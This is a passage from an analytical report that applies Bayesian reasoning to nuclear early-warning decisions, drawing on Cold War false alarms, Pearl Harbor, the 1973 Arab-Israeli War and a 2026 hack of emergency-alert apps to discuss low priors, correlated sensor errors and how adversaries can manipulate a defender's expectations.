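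False alarms during a crisis may be especially likely to be left out of the historical record. Sagan found omissions in the official reports on the Cuban radars, and NORAD's own history of late 1962 covered the crisis in six of its 88 pages, according to the American Historical Association. A commenter on Kelly's article who claimed to have operated the Alabama radar that autumn remembered another launch alarm, which the crew quickly recognised as false. The account is unconfirmed, but it would add to Sagan's three alarms, none of which came from that radar.

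These gaps could make the warning system look more dangerous than it was if the missing alarms are ones that officers dismissed within seconds, or safer if they are ones that embarrassed a command. In June 1980, Brown urged honesty within the government but wanted "a minimum of publicity" for the repairs.

### The missing case

None of the ten alarms shows what would happen if a large, persistent and plausible false attack appeared at the height of a crisis. The closest cases, in October 1962, involved only one or two apparent missiles. Historians often consider 27 October the most dangerous day of that crisis, and Sagan's three alarms fell on the days before and after it. The Tampa alarm came on the morning Moscow announced it would withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and the Laredo alarm came after the announcement.

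In the 1970s, serious false alarms in the United States and the Soviet Union would rarely have coincided with a crisis by chance. Odom wrote in 1979 that he received warning calls two or three times a year. If the two countries spend 0.16% of the time in a crisis, as Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply, alarms at that rate would coincide with a crisis only about once in 250 years. The absence of such a case since 1962 is therefore very weak evidence of how people would handle one.

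That calculation assumes that a crisis does not make false alarms more frequent. They were more frequent in the 1962 crisis because the Air Force rushed unfamiliar radars into service, and there were three false warnings in the radars' first five days. New sensors, relocated radars or hastily changed software could also cause more false alarms in a later crisis, when officers have the most reason to believe a warning.

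Sagan argued that serious political tension could have made officials in 1979 and 1980 jumpier, leading them to launch bombers or worse. There is no way to confirm this from the records, but the response on 3 June 1980 makes it plausible. Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off that day, even though no sensor had detected an attack and relations were tense but not in crisis. In a crisis, the Soviet Union might have noticed those steps and raised its own alert, which American officers could then have taken as confirmation that the attack on their screens was real.

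## Recognising a surprise attack when the assumed prior is low

All ten of those alarms were false, so the officers who rejected them were right. But if an attack seems improbable enough, almost any harmless explanation seems more likely, so a crew may dismiss a real attack too. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts how this happened in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Two US Army privates saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away, which were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. The privates checked the equipment, found no faults and called headquarters, where someone told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers.

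### How much evidence a low prior demands

If the prior odds are zero, multiplying them by a likelihood ratio leaves them at zero, however strong the evidence. Evidence cannot change a prior of 100% either. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid both extremes Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". An analyst can assign a zero unintentionally by rounding or by leaving a scenario off a list.

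Overcoming a very low prior takes a great deal of evidence. Suppose advisers think any one warning event has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. At 78 events a year, that means one attack in about 12,800 years, compared with the running example's ordinary rate of one in 100 years. The table shows the posterior when one, two or three sensors report an attack, each with a likelihood ratio of 999.

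| Sensors reporting an attack | Posterior if their errors are independent | Posterior if 1% of the first sensor's false alerts have a cause that affects every sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two | 50% | 8% |
| Three | 99.9% | 9% |

With independent errors, each new report multiplies the odds by 999. In the last column, the second report is much weaker evidence, because a harmless event that has already fooled the first sensor now has a chance of about 1.1% of fooling the second, instead of 0.1%:

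second sensor's likelihood ratio = 0.999 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91

The third report adds almost no evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If two sensors have both given false alerts, there is a 91% chance that a shared cause is responsible, and that cause would trigger a false alert from the third sensor as well. No number of further sensors would raise the posterior above roughly 9%.

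The shared causes of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 included a computer that handled data from many sensors and a training launch that different sensors could all correctly detect. Shared software is a newer possible cause. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that the simulated attacks used to train machine-learning warning tools depend on intelligence about an adversary's missiles. If that intelligence is wrong, a satellite detector and a radar detector trained on the same simulations could make the same mistake.

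The mistake could also cause an officer to miss an attack. If both detectors fail to detect a new type of missile, an officer who thinks they are independent will count the absence of an alarm twice as evidence that there is no attack.

Requiring several sensors to agree can also cause a real explosion to be missed, a problem that insiders in the US programme for detecting nuclear explosions call "the silent sensor syndrome", according to War on the Rocks. If three independent sensors each detect 90% of explosions, at least one will detect an explosion 99.9% of the time, but all three will detect the same explosion only 73% of the time. Software that reports an explosion only when all three agree would miss more than a quarter of explosions. Weighting each sensor's report by its likelihood ratio avoids this rigid rule, but still requires an estimate of how often the sensors fail together.

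### A Bayesian model of Pearl Harbor

Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstructed the ten days before Pearl Harbor from the viewpoint of an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division. Their model estimates what Japan intended to attack with its aircraft carriers, where the carriers were and when they could arrive. It then assesses whether the analyst should raise an alert.

The model has six possible targets, including Manila Bay in the Philippines and Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. The carriers' orders are either immediate or delayed, which makes twelve scenarios. Blum and Paté-Cornell used documents of the time to set the priors at 55% for Manila Bay and 6.2% for Oahu. After they updated on the breakdown of talks between the United States and Japan and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming, the probabilities rose to 85.5% for Manila Bay and 9.5% for Oahu.

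An Army analysis of July 1941 did not include Hawaii in its list of places Japan might try to occupy. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu to their model because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". If they had used only the Army's list, the prior for Oahu would have been zero, and no later signal could have raised it.

The only signal after 26 November was radio silence. The model divides the Pacific into triangles and moves the carriers in half-day steps, usually towards their target. It gives silence an 80% probability if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean out of range of any target, 50% if they were near most of the targets, and 20% if they were near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific. One silent half-day was therefore weak evidence of where the carriers were, because it was at most four times as probable in one place as in another.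 The model also allows for neither US listening station working, in which case silence would not be evidence of the carriers' location at all. It treats sources that depend on each other as a single source.

As the silence continued, the chance of an imminent attack on Manila Bay fell, because carriers heading there should already have arrived. The chance of an attack on Oahu rose slowly, and on 6 December, the day before the attack, the model's estimate of the probability of an attack there within a week was only 2.5%. The Office of Naval Intelligence had taken the same silence to mean that the carriers were in port.

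Even so, the model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was far lower still. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an alert would cost a hundred-thousandth as much as an unprepared fleet would lose in an attack, so an alert was worthwhile if the chance of attack exceeded about 0.001%.

The alert is less impressive than its date suggests. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how US commanders weighed these consequences, so they chose the values themselves, and they acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to such choices. They also assume that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That was reasonable in December 1941, when US commanders thought war with Japan was inevitable, but it would be a poor assumption for nuclear warning, where an attack may never come.

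The updated probabilities also depended heavily on the priors. If every scenario had started out equally probable, the chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December would have been 16% instead of 71%. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that analysts can use the model to process evidence consistently, but not to find out that their prior is wrong.

### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised both Israeli and American intelligence. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could offset Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the concept", which Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* describes as an assessment that war was improbable. It was based on good intelligence but was out of date, because in 1972 the Egyptian president,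 Anwar Sadat, had decided to force negotiations by fighting a limited war with the weapons he had.

*Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an official US review that called the evidence before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". A CIA report of 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front, and said that all units should be in position by the end of the month. On 4 October, US agencies still considered major hostilities unlikely.

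American analysts tended to assume that Israel would know if anyone was about to attack it, so their agreement with Israeli intelligence was not independent confirmation.

The harmless explanation was also reasonable. For two years, Sadat had repeatedly threatened war without starting one, and the troop movements resembled earlier exercises, which Egypt had used partly to lower Israeli suspicion. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, notes that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade intelligence officers that October, when he was right.

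The alarm in May might have been correct. If an attacker cancels because the defender has prepared, a correct warning looks the same as a false one. Elazar's colleagues could not know which this was, so the absence of an attack was weaker evidence against him than it seemed.

Historians disagree about how much of the failure to blame on the concept. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph's argument that Israel's leaders put too much faith in a secret intelligence tool called the "special means of collection". In Bayesian terms, that would be an error about the evidence, not the prior. Silence from a secret source is evidence against an attack only if the source is working and would detect the preparations. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* questions the standard account, which it traces to the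 official commission of inquiry, and points out that planners need working assumptions.

### A low prior and a refusal to update

Both surprises followed many warnings, but scholars explain the disbelief differently. Wohlstetter (1962) emphasised in *Pearl Harbor* how hard the evidence was to read. Different agencies held different pieces, and many other signals suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes Wohlstetter's finding that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations". On this view, the likelihood ratios were modest, and the signs look obvious only in hindsight.

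In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts put more of the blame on political leaders, who received warnings and did not believe them. In the earlier article, he attributed the failure of 1973 largely to people who disregarded signs of war because those signs contradicted finished reports that war was unlikely.

An officer who discounts an alert because attacks are rare counts the prior twice. In the running example, cutting the alert's likelihood ratio from 999 to 10 for this reason lowers the posterior in an ordinary year from 11% to 0.1%.

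People can also fail to update by judging each sign separately. Suppose the chance of war this month is 1%, and four independent signs appear, each five times as likely if war is coming than if it is not. The probability should rise to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%. An analyst who dismisses each sign because 5% is too low to worry about, and then starts again from 1%, will still estimate only 5% after the fourth sign.

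But the signs of 1973 were not all independent, because one large exercise could explain many of them. If such an exercise had a 10% chance of happening that month and would produce all four signs, their combined likelihood ratio could not exceed 10, and the chance of war would rise to at most about 9%. A careful analyst would then look for something an exercise would not produce. On the night of 4 October, Israeli intelligence learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. The head of military intelligence was troubled that he could not explain this, but he still assessed war as improbable.

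An analyst can have a good forecasting record without updating on new evidence. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was reputedly wrong only twice. A better test of updating is to ask analysts beforehand which observations would raise their estimate and by how much, then check whether the estimate changes when those observations are made.

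### The dispute over a nuclear attack without a crisis

A nuclear attack without a preceding crisis would come while the ordinary, low prior was still in use. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review was the first to address this possibility publicly. In it, the US government said it would keep some forces on daily alert, with the option of launching them promptly.

In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley welcomed the change but doubted that crews were ready. Exercises usually begin with a political confrontation, and planners announce them months ahead. Even when launches come without notice, many watch officers treat the surprise scenario as a training obligation. This is testimony from people who know the system, not a measurement, but it fits the laboratory finding that people demand more evidence for targets they rarely see. Nuño and Standley want exercises that start with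 an unexpected attack.

The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* summarises the traditional argument for prompt launch: if a government waits, nobody can be certain that an attack would not paralyse its command system, and even if the system survived, retaliation would be much less effective.

McDonnell (2018) replied in *Prove It* that the risk of a surprise attack is probably not significant. US submarines could destroy any attacker even if the US lost all its bombers and land-based missiles, so no leader could expect to benefit from striking in peacetime. McDonnell also objected that the review assumed the threat without comparing it with the danger of a mistaken launch, and warned that training for surprise might make crews too ready to act.

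Nuño and Standley argue that even a small probability can be a large risk if the consequences are terrible enough. McDonnell accepts this but wants the same reasoning applied to mistaken launches. Leaving deterrence aside, readiness for prompt launch is worthwhile only if:

yearly chance of a surprise attack > R × yearly chance of a mistaken launch that readiness adds

R is again the harm from a mistaken launch divided by the harm from failing to launch. If R is 1,000 and readiness adds a one in 100,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of a surprise attack would have to exceed 1% a year to justify readiness, which is the total chance of attack in an ordinary year in the running example. Deterrence could change this result, because preventing an attack avoids far more harm than responding to one. Neither side gives a figure for any of these quantities.

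The two proposals are easier to reconcile than they seem in the debate, because crews can learn to recognise and report an unexpected attack even if no missile is ready for immediate launch. McDonnell's objection is much stronger against prompt launch than against better training.

### Safeguards against a missed attack

#### A minimum prior

A lower limit on the prior prevents it from being zero, but the limit needs a justification. A minimum of one in 1,000 per event would imply an attack about every 13 years. A single alert with a likelihood ratio of 999 would then raise the probability of attack to 50%, and false alerts that strong would also occur about every 13 years.

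Allowing for doubt about the prior gives a more defensible minimum. Suppose an adviser believes the right figure is one in a million, but admits a 10% chance that it is 1 in 7,801, the figure for an ordinary year. The weighted average is about 1 in 73,000, almost 14 times the adviser's figure. Reports from two independent sensors would then give a posterior of 93% instead of 50%. The list of scenarios also needs an entry for attacks that nobody has described, like the one for unpredicted action in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model.

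#### Dissenting review

Israel's military intelligence department was the country's only source of intelligence analysis in 1973, so leaders had no rival assessment to compare with it. Just before the war, five of the department's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but its written estimate gave a low probability. Political and military leaders did not know about this disagreement. Telling them each analyst's estimate might have helped more than appointing someone to argue the opposite case.

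Betts doubts that formal dissent can prevent such failures. Leaders have little time for it and struggle to judge between experts who disagree, and a process that strengthens correct minority views will also strengthen mistaken ones. For missile warning, a review is practical only before an alert, when there is time to question the prior and the assumption that the sensors are independent.

#### Triggers fixed in advance

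Governments can decide in a quiet period which signs will lead to which precautions. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes that leaders occupied with current events may neglect dangers that seem improbable, even serious ones. With triggers agreed in advance, leaders can take easy precautions against an attack before they believe one is coming.

The trigger must respond to imperfect information. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, associates unambiguous warning with high-confidence assessments and ambiguous warning with moderate and some low-confidence ones. Forces that wait for high confidence may have no time left to prepare. If a government sends more submarines to sea whenever the chance of attack reaches 5%, as many as 19 in 20 of these precautions will prove unnecessary. Agreeing to this rate beforehand would protect officers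 from losing credibility as Elazar did. It would also show whether the government could sustain such frequent precautions. Fixed triggers suit only steps that leaders can reverse, and an adversary who learns of the triggers may try to avoid them or set them off.

#### Forces that survive a missed warning

The most dependable safeguard is a force that can retaliate even if everyone misjudges the warning. Falcone and colleagues cite submarines, as well as simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of US land-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. They support "decide-under-attack", a policy proposed by James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. The strike would go ahead even if the president died or lost communications.

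The delay gives evidence time to arrive, but once the president has given the order, the launch goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications, though they expect backup channels to reduce this danger. If a cancellation had a 1% chance of failing to get through, a delayed order after the running example's alert would carry a 0.06% chance of a mistaken launch in the 30-day crisis, compared with 6% for an immediate launch. In an ordinary year, when the alert is probably false, the delayed order would carry a 0.9% chance. Submarines that need no order until the facts are clear avoid this risk, provided that someone with authority to give the order also survives.

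## Protecting the prior from an adversary

An adversary decides whether to attack, can influence how probable the defender thinks an attack is, and may wait for a day when nobody expects one. So far, this report has ignored these choices and treated the chance of attack as something for advisers to estimate, like the chance of a storm.

### Exercises and false alarms that lower the prior

Egypt's deception of Israel before October 1973 worked partly because its exercises were real. Abouseada, an Egyptian brigadier general, explains in *The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6 1973* (2000) that headquarters held a strategic exercise every year from autumn 1968. Each year the army became more able to carry out its war plan, until in 1973 the exercise became the attack. Egypt also mobilised reservists at regular intervals, so that most of them would be ready when the attack began. As part of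 the deception, it announced that the 1973 exercise would start on 1 October and last the usual seven days.

Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* states more directly that the manoeuvres were meant to make Israel put its forces on alert periodically until it grew used to them, and to test how quickly it responded. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, the manoeuvres also misled the CIA's Middle East expert, who believed that Egypt was exercising as it had in the previous two years. Both Egyptian accounts date from after the attack succeeded, so they may present some good luck as planning.

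A government that needs five years to prepare an attack would hold five harmless exercises first, just as a government that is only training would. The five harmless exercises from 1968 to 1972 therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two explanations, and should not make the peaceful one more probable. If an analyst starts by treating every rate of attack as equally plausible, the estimated chance that the next exercise is an attack falls from 50% to 14% after five harmless ones, and to about 5% after 20. But this calculation assumes that every exercise carries the same independent chance of war, which is wrong if the government is waiting until it is ready to attack.

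Frequent exercises can also lower the correct prior that any one build-up of troops is an attack, without making the defender any safer. If the chance of attack this year is 10%, a single build-up has about a 10% chance of being the attack, but if there are ten, each has about a 1% chance. A defender who watches only the figure for each build-up will relax, although the yearly danger is the same. Precautions that last all year should depend on the yearly figure.

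False alarms can have a similar effect on warning crews. Nuño and Standley warn in War on the Rocks that operators will be reluctant to declare an emergency after false alarms that an enemy secretly caused. In the running example, harmless events should produce a 99.9% alert about once in 13 years. If three such alerts occur in one year, a crew that treats three in 78 as the new false-alert rate will lower the likelihood ratio from 999 to 26. The next alert in the 30-day crisis will then give a posterior of 29% instead of 94%. The lower figure is correct if whatever caused the false alerts is still present, but much too low if an adversary caused them and has stopped. Crews need to know why the alerts happened before they change the ratio.

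### Signals and scares that raise the prior

In October 1969, President Nixon secretly ordered US nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness, in an operation that lasted nearly three weeks. Burr and Kimball (2002) published declassified records of it in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*. Bombers went on higher alert, some flew over Alaska with nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered as many missile submarines to sea as possible. Planners wanted the Soviet Union to notice without being alarmed. They decided against more reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because of the risk of incidents.

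Burr and Kimball conclude that Nixon wanted the 1969 nuclear alert to worry Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to compromise in peace talks. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, also interpret the alert as a signal about Vietnam. The other main theory is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. But State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. A week after the alert ended, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs complained that it was hard to measure its success because nobody had told him its objectives.

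If the most senior US commanders didn't know what the alert meant, Soviet analysts could hardly have been certain. The president didn't fully control the signal. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how some commanders resisted or ignored orders, while others carried them out more vigorously than the White House intended. The CIA saw no sign of acute Soviet concern, so the alert may have had little effect on the Soviet prior.

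An analyst who sees such an alert must consider coercion as well as attack and routine training. Suppose the analyst begins with a 0.1% chance that the other side is preparing to attack, a 5% chance that it wants to coerce someone, and a 94.9% chance that it is only training. The alert would occur 90% of the time in the first case, 60% in the second and 1% in the third. The analyst should then raise the probability of attack preparation to about 2%. An analyst who left out coercion and added its 5% to training would raise it to 8%.

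Even 2% is more than 20 times the original figure, and the fact that the alert is probably a bluff is not a good reason to dismiss that risk. Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders acting on emotion or psychological bias might carry out a nuclear threat even when that would be irrational. Nixon tried to exploit this possibility. In a 1972 memorandum released by the National Security Archive, his adviser Henry Kissinger described a strategy of making the other side think "we might be 'crazy'".

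Repeated threats can eventually lower the prior instead. The Nautilus Institute mentions that German researchers compiled a 257-page index of Russian statements related to nuclear threats, and of international responses to them, up to June 2023. People who have heard many unfulfilled threats may learn to ignore the next one, as Israel learned to ignore Egyptian exercises.

#### The false alerts of November 2026

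A third party can also cause a scare. On the evening of 1 November 2026, hackers sent false warnings through Air Alert, a Ukrainian app with 6.6 million active users. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, reported warnings of radiation, street fighting in Kyiv and a possible strike by a nuclear-capable Russian missile. The messages used the app's familiar voice and arrived when Ukrainian authorities were already warning of a large Russian attack.

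About three hours later, users of the Russian emergency ministry's app received warnings that nuclear warheads had been launched at Russia. The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) listed ten regions where the warnings appeared, and Kommersant's *Жителям 33 регионов сообщили о ядерной угрозе после кибератаки на МЧС* (2026) reported 33. The text contained profanity and named a Ukrainian interceptor drone as the delivery system, which made it easier to recognise as a hoax.

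A different hacking group claimed responsibility for each attack, and Antoniuk describes the second as retaliation. The Insider reported that nobody had confirmed who was behind either attack. Both governments said their main public warning systems were unaffected, and none of these reports suggests that the messages reached military warning centres.

The danger would be greater if another government mistook such messages for real ones. If it believed that Russia thought itself under attack, it would have good reason to expect a Russian launch. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that propaganda and agitation on social media could be destabilising in a nuclear crisis if they made an enemy's intentions harder to judge. Governments might also blame the wrong state for a hack.

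### A game between attacker and defender

A simple game shows why no fixed prior is safe if the attacker can respond to it. Every 30 days, the attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender chooses whether to prepare, for example by dispersing forces. The payoffs below are assumptions and leave out the damage an attack would do even to a prepared defender.

| | Defender prepared | Defender unprepared |
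|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker −9, defender −1 | Attacker +1, defender −1,000 |
| No attack | Attacker 0, defender −1 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

If q is the chance of attack in the period, preparing is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

1,000q > 1, or q > 0.1%

If a defender's fixed prior is below 0.1%, the defender never prepares. An attacker who knows this gains by attacking, so the true chance of attack becomes 100%. If the prior is above 0.1%, the defender always prepares, so the attacker always holds back and the true chance is zero. Both priors are wrong because the attacker responds to them.

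In the game's equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour. If the defender prepares with probability r, the attacker is indifferent when:

(1 − r) × 1 − r × 9 = 0, or r = 10%

The defender is indifferent when q is 0.1%. The defender therefore prepares in 10% of periods, chosen at random, and the attacker attacks with a probability of 0.1% in each period, or about 1.2% over a year. These probabilities can describe each side's uncertainty about the other, so leaders need not decide at random.

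If the attacker's loss from attacking a prepared defender rises from 9 to 99, the defender prepares in only 1% of periods, but the chance of attack stays at 0.1%. Cutting the cost of preparation to a tenth, however, lowers the chance of attack to 0.01%.

A defender who can credibly commit to preparing in 11% of periods, without revealing which ones, does better still. Attacking then has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker holds back and the defender's average loss falls from 1 to 0.11. But a defender who then estimated the prior from the peaceful record would conclude that preparation was unnecessary and stop, which would make attacking attractive again.

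The game assumes that the attacker knows the defender's rule, cannot see whether the defender is prepared in a given period, and judges the payoffs correctly. It also assumes that preparation does not provoke an attack. If submarines could retaliate after any attack, the attacker's payoff against an unprepared defender might be −100 instead of +1. A rational attacker would then not attack, whatever the defender's prior. But the defender may misjudge the payoffs, as Israel did when it assumed that Egypt would not fight a war it could not win.

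In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, Gat (2024) writes that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. The game suggests a possible reason: attackers who expect the defender to be ready may postpone or cancel their plans, and historians are unlikely to count those plans as failed surprises.

Most research on label shift treats the new class shares as given, not as an opponent's choice. Strategic classification and performative prediction come closer to this problem. The first studies people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier, and the second studies forecasts that change what they forecast. Some online methods for label shift also guarantee that, even if an opponent chooses the class shares, their total error over many events will be only slightly higher than that of the best fixed correction. This guarantee is of little use in missile warning,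 because a method could meet it and still miss the only attack.

### Which arrangements are exposed

A prior that software learns from incoming data is the most vulnerable to manipulation, because an adversary produces much of that data. The adversary can lower the prior with harmless launches or raise it by causing false alerts, even if the estimator works as designed.

Intelligence summaries built from open sources are vulnerable to deception because false reports are easy to publish. If someone would fake a report 5% of the time when no attack is coming, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, however alarming it is. Counting copies as separate reports makes the problem worse. The Russian hoax appeared in the ministry's app and on its official and regional messaging channels. Software that collected these messages could have counted one hack as dozens of official statements.

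An adversary can also exploit a published alert rule by avoiding whatever triggers a precaution, or by triggering it repeatedly until the defender tires of responding. Keeping the whole rule secret isn't necessarily best, because the defender in the game gains from letting the attacker know how often it prepares, though it must hide when it does so.

### Defences and their costs

#### Independent sources

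An adversary finds it harder to influence several sources that get their information in different ways. Lindsay recommends redundancy and a variety of systems as defences against hacking, but notes that redundancy is expensive and gives people more information to process. Different systems are also harder to integrate. Requiring every source to agree would create a new weakness, because the adversary could prevent agreement by suppressing only one.

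#### Limits on how fast the prior may move

A daily limit on changes to the prior reduces the effect of a sudden scare, but it also slows the response to a real crisis. It does little against an adversary who conditions the defender gradually. Even if the prior could fall by no more than 10% a month, it could fall more than 500-fold in five years, roughly the time Egypt spent on its exercises. A minimum prior protects better against a slow decline, although someone has to choose the minimum and pay for the extra precautions it leads to.

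#### Human review of large changes

Reviewers can ask who would gain from a change in the prior and whether that party could have influenced the evidence. They should compare the new prior with the last one they approved, not with yesterday's. If a review were required only when the prior doubled in a day, the prior could rise by 90% a day for five days, about 25-fold in total, without being reviewed.

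Reviewers also need to know about their own side's secret operations, such as the October 1969 alert, or they may mistake the adversary's reaction to them for an unprovoked threat. But telling more people about such operations makes leaks more likely, and every review delays the response to a real crisis.

#### Communication between rivals

A direct channel lets governments explain a hack, an accident or a test before the other side changes its prior. How much a message should count depends on whether the sender has a reason to lie. A country has little reason to deny that it is under attack, so Russia's announcement that hackers had sent the false warnings was credible. A government accused of preparing an attack would deny it whether or not the accusation was true, so its denial is very weak evidence.

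Rivals can also use a communication channel to make threats. In September 1969, Nixon made a prearranged phone call to Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, so that Kissinger could pass on a warning about Vietnam. Egypt's announcement in 1973 showed that advance notice of an exercise doesn't prove it is harmless. Foreign observers could check whether troops are doing what their government announced, but they would also learn things about its forces that the government wants to keep secret.
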